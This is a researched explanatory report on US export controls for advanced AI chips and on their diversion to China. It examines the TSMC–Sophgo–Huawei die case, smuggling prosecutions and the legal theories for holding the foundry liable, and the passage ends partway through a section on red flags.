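# Sanctions on Foundries and Buyers for Diverting Advanced Chips to China

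## How advanced chips are made, controlled and diverted

Advanced AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful ones to China, including those made abroad. Most of these chips come from foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

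Some of these chips still reach Chinese companies that are not allowed to have them. The trade calls this diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled chip to a user or use that its licence or the law does not allow. US officials can punish the foundry that made the chips, the buyers who ordered, passed on or received them, or everyone involved. The main case so far began with Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered chips from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. Those chips later turned up in the AI processors of Huawei, which needs a US licence to receive them.

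### From design to data centre

An H200, one of Nvidia's AI chips, passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no factory, so it sends the design to TSMC, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers, each holding dozens of identical pieces called dies. A packaging firm (sometimes TSMC itself) mounts each die next to stacks of fast, high-bandwidth memory and encloses them as one finished chip. A server maker fits the chips into servers, typically eight in each, and sells the servers to a data centre operator, often through a distributor. The operator may then rent the servers out, so the actual user can be a different company.

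Nvidia knows exactly what its chips can do and who its direct customers are, but it may not know where the hardware is a year later. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting restricted Nvidia chips into China. Two days earlier, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026), he told House members that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. These statements can both be true, because a designer that sells to an honest-looking buyer doesn't know where the chip goes afterwards unless it tracks the hardware.

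The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why a foundry has limited knowledge of the chips it makes. A foundry always knows which generation of manufacturing process, or node, it is using. But its contract may forbid it to study the customer's design file, and even with access to the file, it can struggle to tell how powerful the finished chip will be. If another firm does the packaging, a die that did not seem powerful at the foundry can end up in a product that exceeds the legal limit. The foundry's information about the final user comes mostly from the designer.

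A packaging firm can count the dies and memory stacks that go into each chip, but its customer, like the foundry's, is usually the chip designer. The server maker knows who paid for the servers and where they were shipped. Only the data-centre operator deals with users directly, and even its tenant may be a reseller or a shell company. Several contracts therefore separate the companies that understand the chip's power from those that can see who uses it.

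### What US law controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which get their legal authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS can require a licence because of what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it.

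BIS classifies goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and advanced computing chips fall under ECCN 3A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform roughly 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the threshold of 4,800. In October 2023 BIS added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Under this test, a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also falls under the tightest part of the control if its density reaches 5.92. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) notes that without the test, a buyer could have matched a restricted chip by buying a larger number of smaller chips.

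The same 2023 rule tied the licence requirement to companies as well as places. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence to send a 3A090 chip anywhere in the world if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, even if the chip never leaves Singapore. BIS kept this test in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), known here as the Remote Access Rule. The rule also added a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusual risk of diversion, but it exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting terms. A headquarters test depends on honest ownership records, so a shell company with hidden owners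 can evade it.

BIS also restricts particular companies by naming them on its Entity List. Nobody may supply a listed company with items subject to the EAR without a licence, and for some companies this requirement covers nearly everything BIS regulates, down to ordinary office technology. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the list has traditionally not covered unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the change through 10 January 2027 during a trade truce with China.

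US export controls reach factories in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product made entirely outside the United States, with no American parts, can still fall under US control if its maker used American technology, software or equipment, even if the product never passes through the country. TSMC's production lines include American machines, and chip designers rely on American design software, so BIS treats the resulting chip as the "direct product" of that technology. For 3A090 chips the rule applies worldwide, and a chip that is subject to the EAR stays subject to it after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

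BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and added a foreign direct product rule specific to the company in 2020. A foundry can therefore need a licence to make chips for Huawei even if the chips are well below the 3A090 thresholds.

### Ordering from a foundry, or buying on the market

A restricted company can get hold of advanced chips in two quite different ways. Call them the foundry route and the resale route.

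On the foundry route, an intermediary submits another company's chip design to a foundry as its own, then passes the finished dies to that company. The scheme may involve lies about both the customer, whose identity the intermediary hides, and the chip. For years, a Chinese designer could lawfully order a chip from TSMC if it was below the 3A090 thresholds and no restricted party would receive it, which created a reason to describe a powerful chip as a weaker one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in January 2025 that this danger was "not hypothetical" and that it had seen persistent attempts to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies. BIS has since tightened its rules. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC responded to the Remote Access Rule by halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer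 obtains a US licence.

The resale route starts with genuine chips that a legitimate designer has already sold. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes three American prosecutions of this kind. In the largest, called Operation Gatekeeper by the Justice Department, prosecutors allege that a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Straw buyers claimed the chips were for customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand. Workers in US warehouses then replaced the maker's labels with an invented brand, and the goods were listed as "adapters" in the paperwork. One defendant has pleaded guilty. In another case, the defendants allegedly bought chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which was not in the chip business. The third case involves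 a California company formed 20 days after the licence requirement began. It allegedly shipped chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia and received money from Chinese companies not named on the shipping documents.

The foundry is a party to the diversion on the foundry route, but not on the resale route. On the foundry route, it sells to the intermediary and makes the shipment that may break US law, whether or not it knows about the diversion. It also had a chance to ask questions before starting production. On the resale route, TSMC has typically made an H200 die for Nvidia, a designer that BIS has approved and that has told TSMC the truth about the chip. That transaction is legitimate. The diverter enters several sales later and has no dealings with the foundry, so fining the foundry would do little to stop someone from relabelling servers in a warehouse.

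For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, without the chips leaving those countries. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Remote Access Rule now requires a licence for supplying a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already forbade exporting chips for this purpose, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

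### Chips that reach China with a licence

An advanced chip in a Chinese data centre may have been exported legally rather than diverted. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny applications to export chips of the H200's class to China. Since 15 January, it has considered them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that the H200 and AMD's MI325X both meet. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the other conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before each shipment. The buyer must vet its own customers, and no company on the Entity List may take part. BIS still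 presumes it will deny applications for shipments from third countries.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to congressional data in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). BIS approval does not guarantee delivery, because Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to favour Chinese processors. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under Beijing's own case-by-case permits came only in August. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

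Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia, the main seller, announced without giving a reason that it was no longer shipping them. As of early December 2026, the January policy remains in force, so companies can still apply for licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued against tightening the policy.

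A chip's model and the date it reached China therefore matter to an investigator. An H200 that arrived in September 2026 may have come with a licence, but one that arrived in 2025 did not come under this policy. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips are too powerful to qualify. The policy also cannot explain TSMC-made dies in a Huawei processor, because Huawei is on the Entity List.

### Penalties and listing

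US authorities can respond to an established diversion in three ways. BIS can bring a civil case, which usually ends in a fine. Civil liability is generally strict, so BIS need not prove intent. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in transactions subject to the EAR. The Justice Department can bring a criminal case, in which it must prove wilful misconduct and individuals can go to prison. Civil and criminal cases can run at the same time. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, settled with both agencies over exports to a listed Chinese entity. Morrison Foerster reported a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures.

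ECRA lets BIS add foreign parties to the Entity List if the government judges them a threat to national security or foreign policy. No court has to find a violation first, so listing is quick. A listed company pays no fine but loses access to supplies. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips, while an investigation into possible diversion was still open. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that Nvidia can no longer sell to it without a licence. Because listing restricts only future sales, it is a poor substitute for a penalty when the company already has the chips.

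An enforcer choosing among these measures first has to establish who designed the chip, who made the dies, and which intermediaries passed them to the restricted company. On the foundry route, the enforcer then decides whether the foundry's own conduct broke the law and, if so, how large the penalty should be. The next choice is whether to prosecute, fine or list the buyers, some of whom are beyond the practical reach of American courts. Only then can officials compare what each measure would achieve and decide where to put their effort. They must also decide what foundries have to check before accepting new orders, and work out how much strain the approach will put on Taiwan and other allies and whether BIS has the staff and information to carry it out.

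## What happened in the TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei case

TSMC could legally make chips for Huawei until the US rule aimed at Huawei took full effect in September 2020. It made the Ascend 910, the AI processor that Huawei released in 2019. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reports that TSMC stopped all shipments to Huawei after 15 September 2020. Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips before the deadline and still used one in a laptop it released in late 2023.

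Huawei's next AI processor, the Ascend 910B, appeared in servers as early as 2022. Huawei denies launching it, although the search company Baidu ordered more than 1,000 units in 2023. Outsiders mostly assumed that its dies came from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, which was already making 7-nanometre phone chips for Huawei. US officials doubted that SMIC could make such chips in large quantities.

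### The discovery in October 2024

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings, bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and found that the main die in its 910B processor came from TSMC. Asia Times dates the TechInsights report to 9 October 2024. TechInsights told TSMC, which notified the US Commerce Department, according to a Reuters story in The Standard.

A Taiwanese official gave the news agency AFP a more exact account, reported in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). On 11 October, TSMC discovered that chips it had made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. It stopped shipping to that customer and alerted the American and Taiwanese authorities. TSMC did not name the customer to Taiwan's economics ministry, but the ministry knew that it was a client from before the 2020 deadline.

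On 18 October 2024 The Information, an American news site, reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC. TSMC replied the same day that it was a law-abiding company (Taipei Times, 2024). Bloomberg reported the teardown on 22 October, and by 27 October The Information and Reuters had named the customer as Sophgo. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Edge Malaysia, that Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B. TSMC declined to comment. From 11 November the US government made TSMC stop shipping AI chips of 7 nanometres or below to China, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List.

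Sophgo's orders are usually dated to 2023 and 2024, the years given in a letter to BIS from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). No purchase order or invoice is public.

### What a teardown can identify

To find out where a die came from, an analyst removes the package, grinds the die away layer by layer and photographs each layer under a microscope. The images show the spacing of the transistors and wires, the number of wiring layers and the shape of the memory cells. These details differ between foundries, even when both call their process "7-nanometre", so the analyst can compare them with dies of known origin. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* covers the 2019 processor's manufacturing process, wiring layers and memory cells.

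TechInsights matched the main die in the 910B to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process for high clock speeds, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. The packaging resembled TSMC's technique for mounting a die beside its memory on a thin slice of silicon, but the analysts suspected it was a Chinese copy. If they are right, bare dies left Taiwan and a Chinese firm packaged them. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites industry sources who describe the same method.

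A teardown cannot show who paid for a die or how it travelled. When the news broke, heise online's *Surprise* listed three explanations. Huawei might have been using stock from before September 2020, TSMC might still have been making chips for Huawei (directly or through other companies), or SMIC might have learned to copy TSMC's process more precisely than anyone expected. The reported match with Sophgo's order favours the second explanation, with Sophgo as the intermediary. A year later, TSMC said in Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) that it had halted manufacturing and shipments of the die since October 2024. This also favours the second explanation, because TSMC could hardly have halted production of a die that it had last made in 2020 or that SMIC was making.

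Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* disagrees about which die this was. It maintains that TSMC had nothing to do with the 910B and instead made the original Ascend 910 die again in 2023 and 2024. The process evidence counts against this, since TSMC made the original die on a different 7-nanometre process, N7+. Which die it was matters for judging TSMC, because a foundry could more easily have recognised a die it had already made for Huawei.

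### How the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei

Reuters could not determine how the die reached Huawei's processor, and nobody has published contracts, shipping papers, payment records or other evidence that shows it. Sophgo may have sold the dies to Huawei directly, or another company may have acted in between. It is also unclear who first supplied Sophgo with the design.

Sophgo denies any part in it. In a statement on 27 October 2024, it said that it had never had "any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and had complied with US export controls. It also said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove this, according to Data Center Dynamics. Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining equipment affiliated with Sophgo, also denied involvement. The denials are somewhat plausible because, as heise online pointed out, Bitmain depends on TSMC's advanced processes and had a lot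 to lose. But Sophgo's denial is hard to reconcile with the reported match, because although someone could have taken a few dies from its supply without its knowledge, they could not have taken millions.

US lawmakers make stronger claims about Sophgo than the public evidence supports. Moolenaar's 2026 letter calls it Huawei's "front company", and an earlier letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) refers to a "Huawei shell company". But Sophgo had its own business designing AI chips for tasks such as video analysis, and its customers include Chinese state universities and police stations. Corporate records that Reuters reviewed show that Micree Zhan, who co-founded Bitmain and Sophgo, still indirectly owned 23 percent of Sophgo's Xiamen company in late 2024. No published ownership details name Huawei as a shareholder. "Intermediary" is therefore a safer word, though even that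 rests on the match and on anonymous sources.

The Commerce Department has not publicly accused TSMC of knowing where the dies were going. Bloomberg reported that Sophgo did not disclose that it would resell them to Huawei. TSMC has repeatedly said that it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. That can be true of direct sales even if its dies reached Huawei through Sophgo, but it does not settle whether TSMC broke the law.

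### How many dies Huawei received

The first press reports, in October 2024, said TSMC had shipped "hundreds of thousands of chips" to Sophgo but did not explain where the number came from. Later estimates are several times higher.

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites unnamed government officials who said in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for the 910B and that Huawei now had all of them. In April 2025 Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, put the total at nearly 3 million. His figure, given in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, covers chips that matched Sophgo's design and "likely" ended up with Huawei. The report doesn't explain how he arrived at it.

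Later that month the research firm SemiAnalysis published *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which gave a figure of 2.9 million dies and put the value of the wafers at about $500 million. SemiAnalysis credits the charts to its own model of the data-centre industry, but the part of the article open to non-subscribers does not show the calculation. The two figures work out at about $172 a die. CSIS calculates that a standard wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of this size, so 2.9 million dies would take at least 36,000 wafers.

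Moolenaar's 2026 letter values the orders at $500 million, but its footnote leads back to SemiAnalysis. The 2025 letter's "nearly three million chips" cites the Reuters report with Heim's estimate. So the letters don't independently confirm either number. TSMC's invoices would presumably settle both, and BIS is much better placed than any outside analyst to obtain them.

For Huawei, the number of working processors matters more than the number of dies. The 910B uses one of these dies, and its successor, the Ascend 910C, uses two. Assembling the two dies with their memory ruins some units. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived this step. The table shows how many 910Cs each estimate would yield if Huawei put every die into a 910C.

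| Estimate of dies | Source | 910Cs with no losses | 910Cs if 75 percent survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of thousands | Early press reports | Under 500,000 | Under 375,000 |
| More than 2 million | CSIS | More than 1 million | More than 750,000 |
| About 2.9 million | Patel and colleagues | 1.45 million | About 1.09 million |

In practice, Huawei used some of the dies in 910Bs. Patel and colleagues calculated that the stock was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, but making that many would take all 2.9 million dies, with none lost. If only 75 percent of the dies survived, those set aside for 910Cs would produce fewer than 790,000 of them. The total would fall further if the 2.9 million includes dies that were already defective when they left TSMC, or if Huawei kept some as spares.

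*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a later SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those processors need about 2 million dies before losses, and some of the dies came from SMIC. This roughly fits the article's forecast that the TSMC stock would last into 2026. But the 2.9 million figure also came from SemiAnalysis, so the comparison mainly shows that the firm's numbers are consistent with one another.

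### Foreign parts in the Ascend 910C

In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had also taken apart the 910C and again found TSMC dies. One sample contained high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and another contained memory from SK hynix, also a South Korean company. Both were of an older generation, HBM2E. TSMC responded that the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die". If so, Huawei was using up its stock, and the 910C was not a sign of a new leak.

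Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that every Huawei 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained used TSMC dies. TSMC dies were therefore probably common in Huawei's processors at the time, but a few teardowns of samples that were not chosen at random cannot show how many of the processors contain foreign dies.

SK hynix told Bloomberg that it had stopped all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it had no business relationships with restricted entities. Bloomberg could not establish when or how Huawei got the memory. SemiAnalysis attributes the supply partly to timing. The US government announced controls on selling this kind of memory to China on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million memory stacks in that gap, out of 11.4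 million in total, and that Chinese customers passed the stock on to Huawei. Adding other suppliers and routes brings their total to 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which would cover all the TSMC dies.

The second part concerns what happened once the controls were in force. They covered loose memory stacks, but a company could still ship a finished chip containing memory to China if the chip was weak enough. SemiAnalysis alleges that some companies exploited this exception in the following steps:

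1. CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's memory in Greater China, sold HBM2E to Faraday, a chip-design services company.
2. Faraday had a packaging firm, SPIL, mount the memory beside a cheap 16-nanometre die.
3. Faraday shipped the resulting chips to China.
4. Chinese companies could then melt the solder and recover the memory. SemiAnalysis suspects that the packaging used weak, low-temperature solder to make this easier.

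The published evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. CoAsia's revenue rose sharply after the controls began. By September 2025 it had returned to normal, which led SemiAnalysis to believe that the trade had stopped. SemiAnalysis did not trace a particular memory stack to a Huawei processor. Samsung told Wccftech that it strictly complies with US export rules. Memory recovered through this route may have reached Huawei, but the stockpile from before the controls could also account for what TechInsights found.

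### The PowerAIR case

The Sophgo discovery led TSMC to review its other customers, and by early 2025 it had reportedly cut off a second one, a Singapore company called PowerAIR. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ends contract with Singapore-based company over alleged Huawei ties*, TSMC could not identify who would use the chips PowerAIR had ordered and suspected a connection to Huawei. The South China Morning Post broke the story, citing unnamed sources. PowerAIR had existed only since September 2023. Broersma's *TSMC Cuts Off Singapore Company Amidst Huawei Fallout* reports that the newspaper could not contact the company, which had no official website and no listed phone number or email address.

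The evidence linking PowerAIR to Huawei is much weaker than in Sophgo's case. Taiwan News wrote that the review had found a TSMC chip in a Huawei processor, but it seems to have confused PowerAIR with Sophgo, since the TechInsights discovery came first and prompted the review. No published teardown connects a PowerAIR order to a Huawei product. The US government later blacklisted PowerAIR as well, according to GuruFocus' *TSMC Chips Found in Huawei AI Gear*.

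In September 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that it believed Huawei was also using shell companies to have its data-centre CPU and some of its networking chips made by TSMC. It did not name the companies.

### What was visible when Sophgo placed its orders

TSMC knew that it was making a large die for a Chinese company. CSIS gives the area as 665.61 square millimetres, slightly more than a square inch. Heim told Reuters that the design was for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, because it might be diverted to a firm like Huawei.

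Sources disagree about how much TSMC could tell from the design. A customer sends the foundry a layout file containing every shape on every layer of the chip. The foundry checks that its process can make those shapes and then produces the masks that print them. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in* argues that TSMC cannot work out from this who developed the chip or where it will go. heise online, however, considers it clear that nobody could order chips from TSMC without the foundry realising what it was producing. Both may be partly right, because a large AI die has a recognisable structure, with many copies of the same computing unit, but that structure does not identify the chip's real owner.

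We can estimate the die's performance from Huawei's later products. Patel and colleagues report that a Huawei system with 384 910C chips performs 300,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 390 trillion for each of the 768 dies, or a TPP of roughly 6,250, which is above the control threshold of 4,800. The performance density is about 9.4, also well above the limit of 5.92. TSMC did not have these measurements when it took the orders, and a die's speed also depends on how its owner runs it. No public record shows what performance Sophgo declared.

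TSMC could see the size of the orders as they built up. If the estimate of 2.9 million is right, Sophgo bought nearly three dies for every H20 (Nvidia's AI chip for the Chinese market) that Nvidia reportedly shipped to China in 2024. Sophgo was a little-known company founded in 2019 that specialised in chips for narrower tasks. Meanwhile, Huawei's 910B was on sale in China, and American officials were openly questioning whether SMIC could make enough 7-nanometre chips.

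TrendForce calls Bitmain the parent company of Sophgo. In 2021 prosecutors in Taiwan raided Bitmain's operations there and accused two of its affiliates of illegally recruiting semiconductor engineers. Data Center Dynamics describes the affiliates as front companies for poaching staff from TSMC and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. Four Taiwanese defendants pleaded guilty and paid fines. TrendForce also mentioned reports that Bitmain hired former Huawei employees as legal representatives and executive directors when Sophgo launched.

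Other facts would have made Sophgo look like a normal customer. Neither Sophgo nor Bitmain was on the Entity List when TSMC took the orders, and the Taiwanese ministry's account suggests that TSMC had worked with Sophgo for years. Unlike PowerAIR, Sophgo had real products and research centres in more than ten cities. Tim Culpan, a journalist in Taipei, reported that TSMC was preparing to make Bitmain's chips at its new Arizona factory in early 2025, and that the two companies were well into pre-production when the Huawei die was discovered.

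## Deciding whether the foundry broke the law

To decide whether TSMC broke US law, BIS has to answer four questions about each shipment to Sophgo. Was the die subject to the EAR? Did TSMC need a licence to ship it? Did TSMC have one? And does the charge BIS wants to bring depend on what TSMC knew?

Whether TSMC had a licence is the easiest question, because BIS can check its own files. Those files are confidential, but TSMC very probably had no licence. No published account of the case mentions one, and BIS's policy at the time was to presume denial of licence applications for such chips. BIS (2023) created an exception that let exporters send some chips to China after 25 days' notice, but it excluded the most powerful data-centre chips.

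BIS could build its case on either of two theories. The Huawei theory is that TSMC broke the law because the dies were for Huawei. The AI-chip theory is that TSMC broke the law by making a controlled AI chip for a company based in China, whoever ended up with it.

### The Huawei theory

A die is subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule for Huawei only if it meets both parts of the rule. The first part concerns US technology in the factory. TSMC meets it, because a single essential machine that is a product of that technology is enough.

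Under BIS guidance, the second part requires the manufacturer to have "knowledge" that the die will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders, or that Huawei is a party to the transaction. A hidden customer can count as a party. BIS explained in 2023 that, under a similar rule for other listed companies, a company is a party if the goods will ultimately go to it.

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS therefore doesn't need an email in which a TSMC manager names Huawei. But a company that carelessly failed to notice a warning sign has arguably not disregarded it consciously.

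If TSMC lacked this knowledge, the Huawei rule didn't cover the die, and TSMC can't have violated it. Strict liability, which makes a company liable whatever it knew or intended, doesn't help BIS here, because knowledge is one of the conditions for the rule to cover the die.

### The AI-chip theory

The rule for advanced computing chips also requires knowledge, but of something much easier to prove. The manufacturer must know where the chip is going, according to BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a summary table of these rules. TSMC knew that Sophgo was a Chinese company.

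The table does not attach the word "knowledge" to the chip's performance. That wording favours BIS, because the natural reading is that whether a chip exceeds the limits does not depend on what the foundry believed. TSMC could reply that nobody can know a controlled chip is going to China without knowing that the chip is controlled. That argument is not absurd, and judges rarely rule on such points because companies usually settle these cases.

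The date of each shipment matters because the rules changed on 17 November 2023. The October 2022 controls remained in force until then, as the National Law Review explains.

Those controls covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. According to Mondaq, BIS then replaced the connection speed test with one for performance density. The Huawei die's estimated TPP of about 6,250 doesn't establish its connection speed, so BIS would need additional evidence of that speed for shipments made before the change.

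BIS would also have to show that those earlier dies were going to China, because the location of the customer's headquarters did not yet matter under the 2022 rule. A Chinese firm is suspected of packaging the dies, which suggests that they were going there. From 17 November 2023, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself, and TSMC needed a licence to supply a Chinese company even if it delivered the dies to a packaging plant in Taiwan. The AI-chip theory is therefore strongest for the eleven months between that date and October 2024, when TSMC stopped shipping.

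If BIS shows that the dies were subject to the EAR as AI chips, that could also help its Huawei theory. In 2023 BIS wrote that once a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR, a company must also consider the other licence requirements, including the Entity List requirement that covers Huawei. BIS could therefore argue that the Huawei theory succeeds without proof that TSMC knew about Huawei.

### If Sophgo misstated the chip's performance

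A customer can make a powerful chip look weaker by declaring a lower clock speed. Suppose a chip has 100,000 units that each multiply and add a pair of 16-bit numbers once per clock cycle, which counts as two operations. At 1.5 gigahertz, it performs 300 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of 4,800. If the customer declares 1 gigahertz, the same layout has a TPP of 3,200.

The intended use matters as well. The 2023 controls did not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres. To pass the Huawei die off as one of these, Sophgo would have had to understate its estimated performance by about a quarter. If Sophgo had admitted that the chip was for data centres, it would have had to claim a TPP below about 2,130, roughly a third of the estimate, for a die of 666 square millimetres to fall outside the controls.

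A false declaration would not change what the die could do, so on the natural reading of the rule TSMC would still have committed a civil violation. But the declaration would make it much harder to show that TSMC acted knowingly. It would also expose Sophgo to a separate charge, because BIS's *Part 764*, the part of the EAR on violations, forbids misleading the US government through another person in order to bring about an export.

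If Sophgo declared the chip's performance accurately, TSMC is in a far worse position, because it would have known that the chip it was making for a Chinese company exceeded the limit. The AI-chip theory requires nothing more. Sophgo's declaration is therefore probably the most important document in the case.

### Which charges require knowledge

The basic civil charge is that a company did something the EAR prohibit. ECRA's list of unlawful acts, in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, defines this charge without mentioning knowledge or intent. Congress did include a knowledge requirement in another item on the list, which forbids selling or transporting goods "with knowledge" of a violation. Its absence from the basic charge supports reading that charge as strict liability.

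Settlements from 2026 show BIS using this charge against companies that misunderstood the law. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, describes two that involved SMIC, which is on the Entity List:

- Coastal PVA Technology, a California supplier of brushes used in chipmaking, told BIS it hadn't known that it needed a licence to sell to SMIC's plants.
- Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, partly assembled machines in the United States and finished them in South Korea. It wrongly concluded that this made them foreign products outside the EAR.

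These settlements are weaker precedents for the TSMC case than they look. Applied Materials knew that it was supplying SMIC, and Coastal shipped some of its goods directly to SMIC. Both companies misunderstood the law, whereas a deceived foundry is mistaken about the facts. In principle, strict liability covers both kinds of mistake, but the settlements don't show that BIS would penalise a company whose customer had lied to it.

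BIS can also charge a company with causing someone else's violation. The wording covers anyone who helps, induces or permits a prohibited act, and again it does not mention knowledge. BIS used this charge against Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Distributors had delivered 884 items, including flowmeters and voltage protectors, to SMIC's Beijing plant. BIS held that Exyte's Shanghai subsidiary had "caused, counseled, procured, and aided" 13 transfers.

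The charge against TSMC would be that it caused or permitted the unlicensed transfer of dies from Sophgo to Huawei. BIS would have to prove that the transfer was illegal, and nobody has published evidence of how it happened. Exyte's subsidiary also allegedly knew that SMIC was the end user, so using the same charge against a foundry that did not know where its dies were going would extend it considerably. The basic charge is simpler because it concerns TSMC's own shipments.

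The charge of acting with knowledge of a violation could apply if TSMC discovered the diversion before October 2024 and kept shipping. According to the Taiwanese official, TSMC stopped shipping when it discovered the diversion.

A criminal conviction requires wilfulness. American courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew its conduct was unlawful, even if it didn't know which regulation it broke. Nothing published so far comes close to proving that TSMC acted wilfully.

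### Red flags in the Sophgo orders

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is part of the EAR, lets a seller rely on what its customer says if nothing looks wrong. Once there is a red flag, the seller has to ask questions. If the answers don't settle the matter, the seller should hold the shipment or take the problem to BIS. A seller can't protect itself by telling its staff not to ask. Ignoring a red flag is evidence of knowledge, though it isn't a separate offence.

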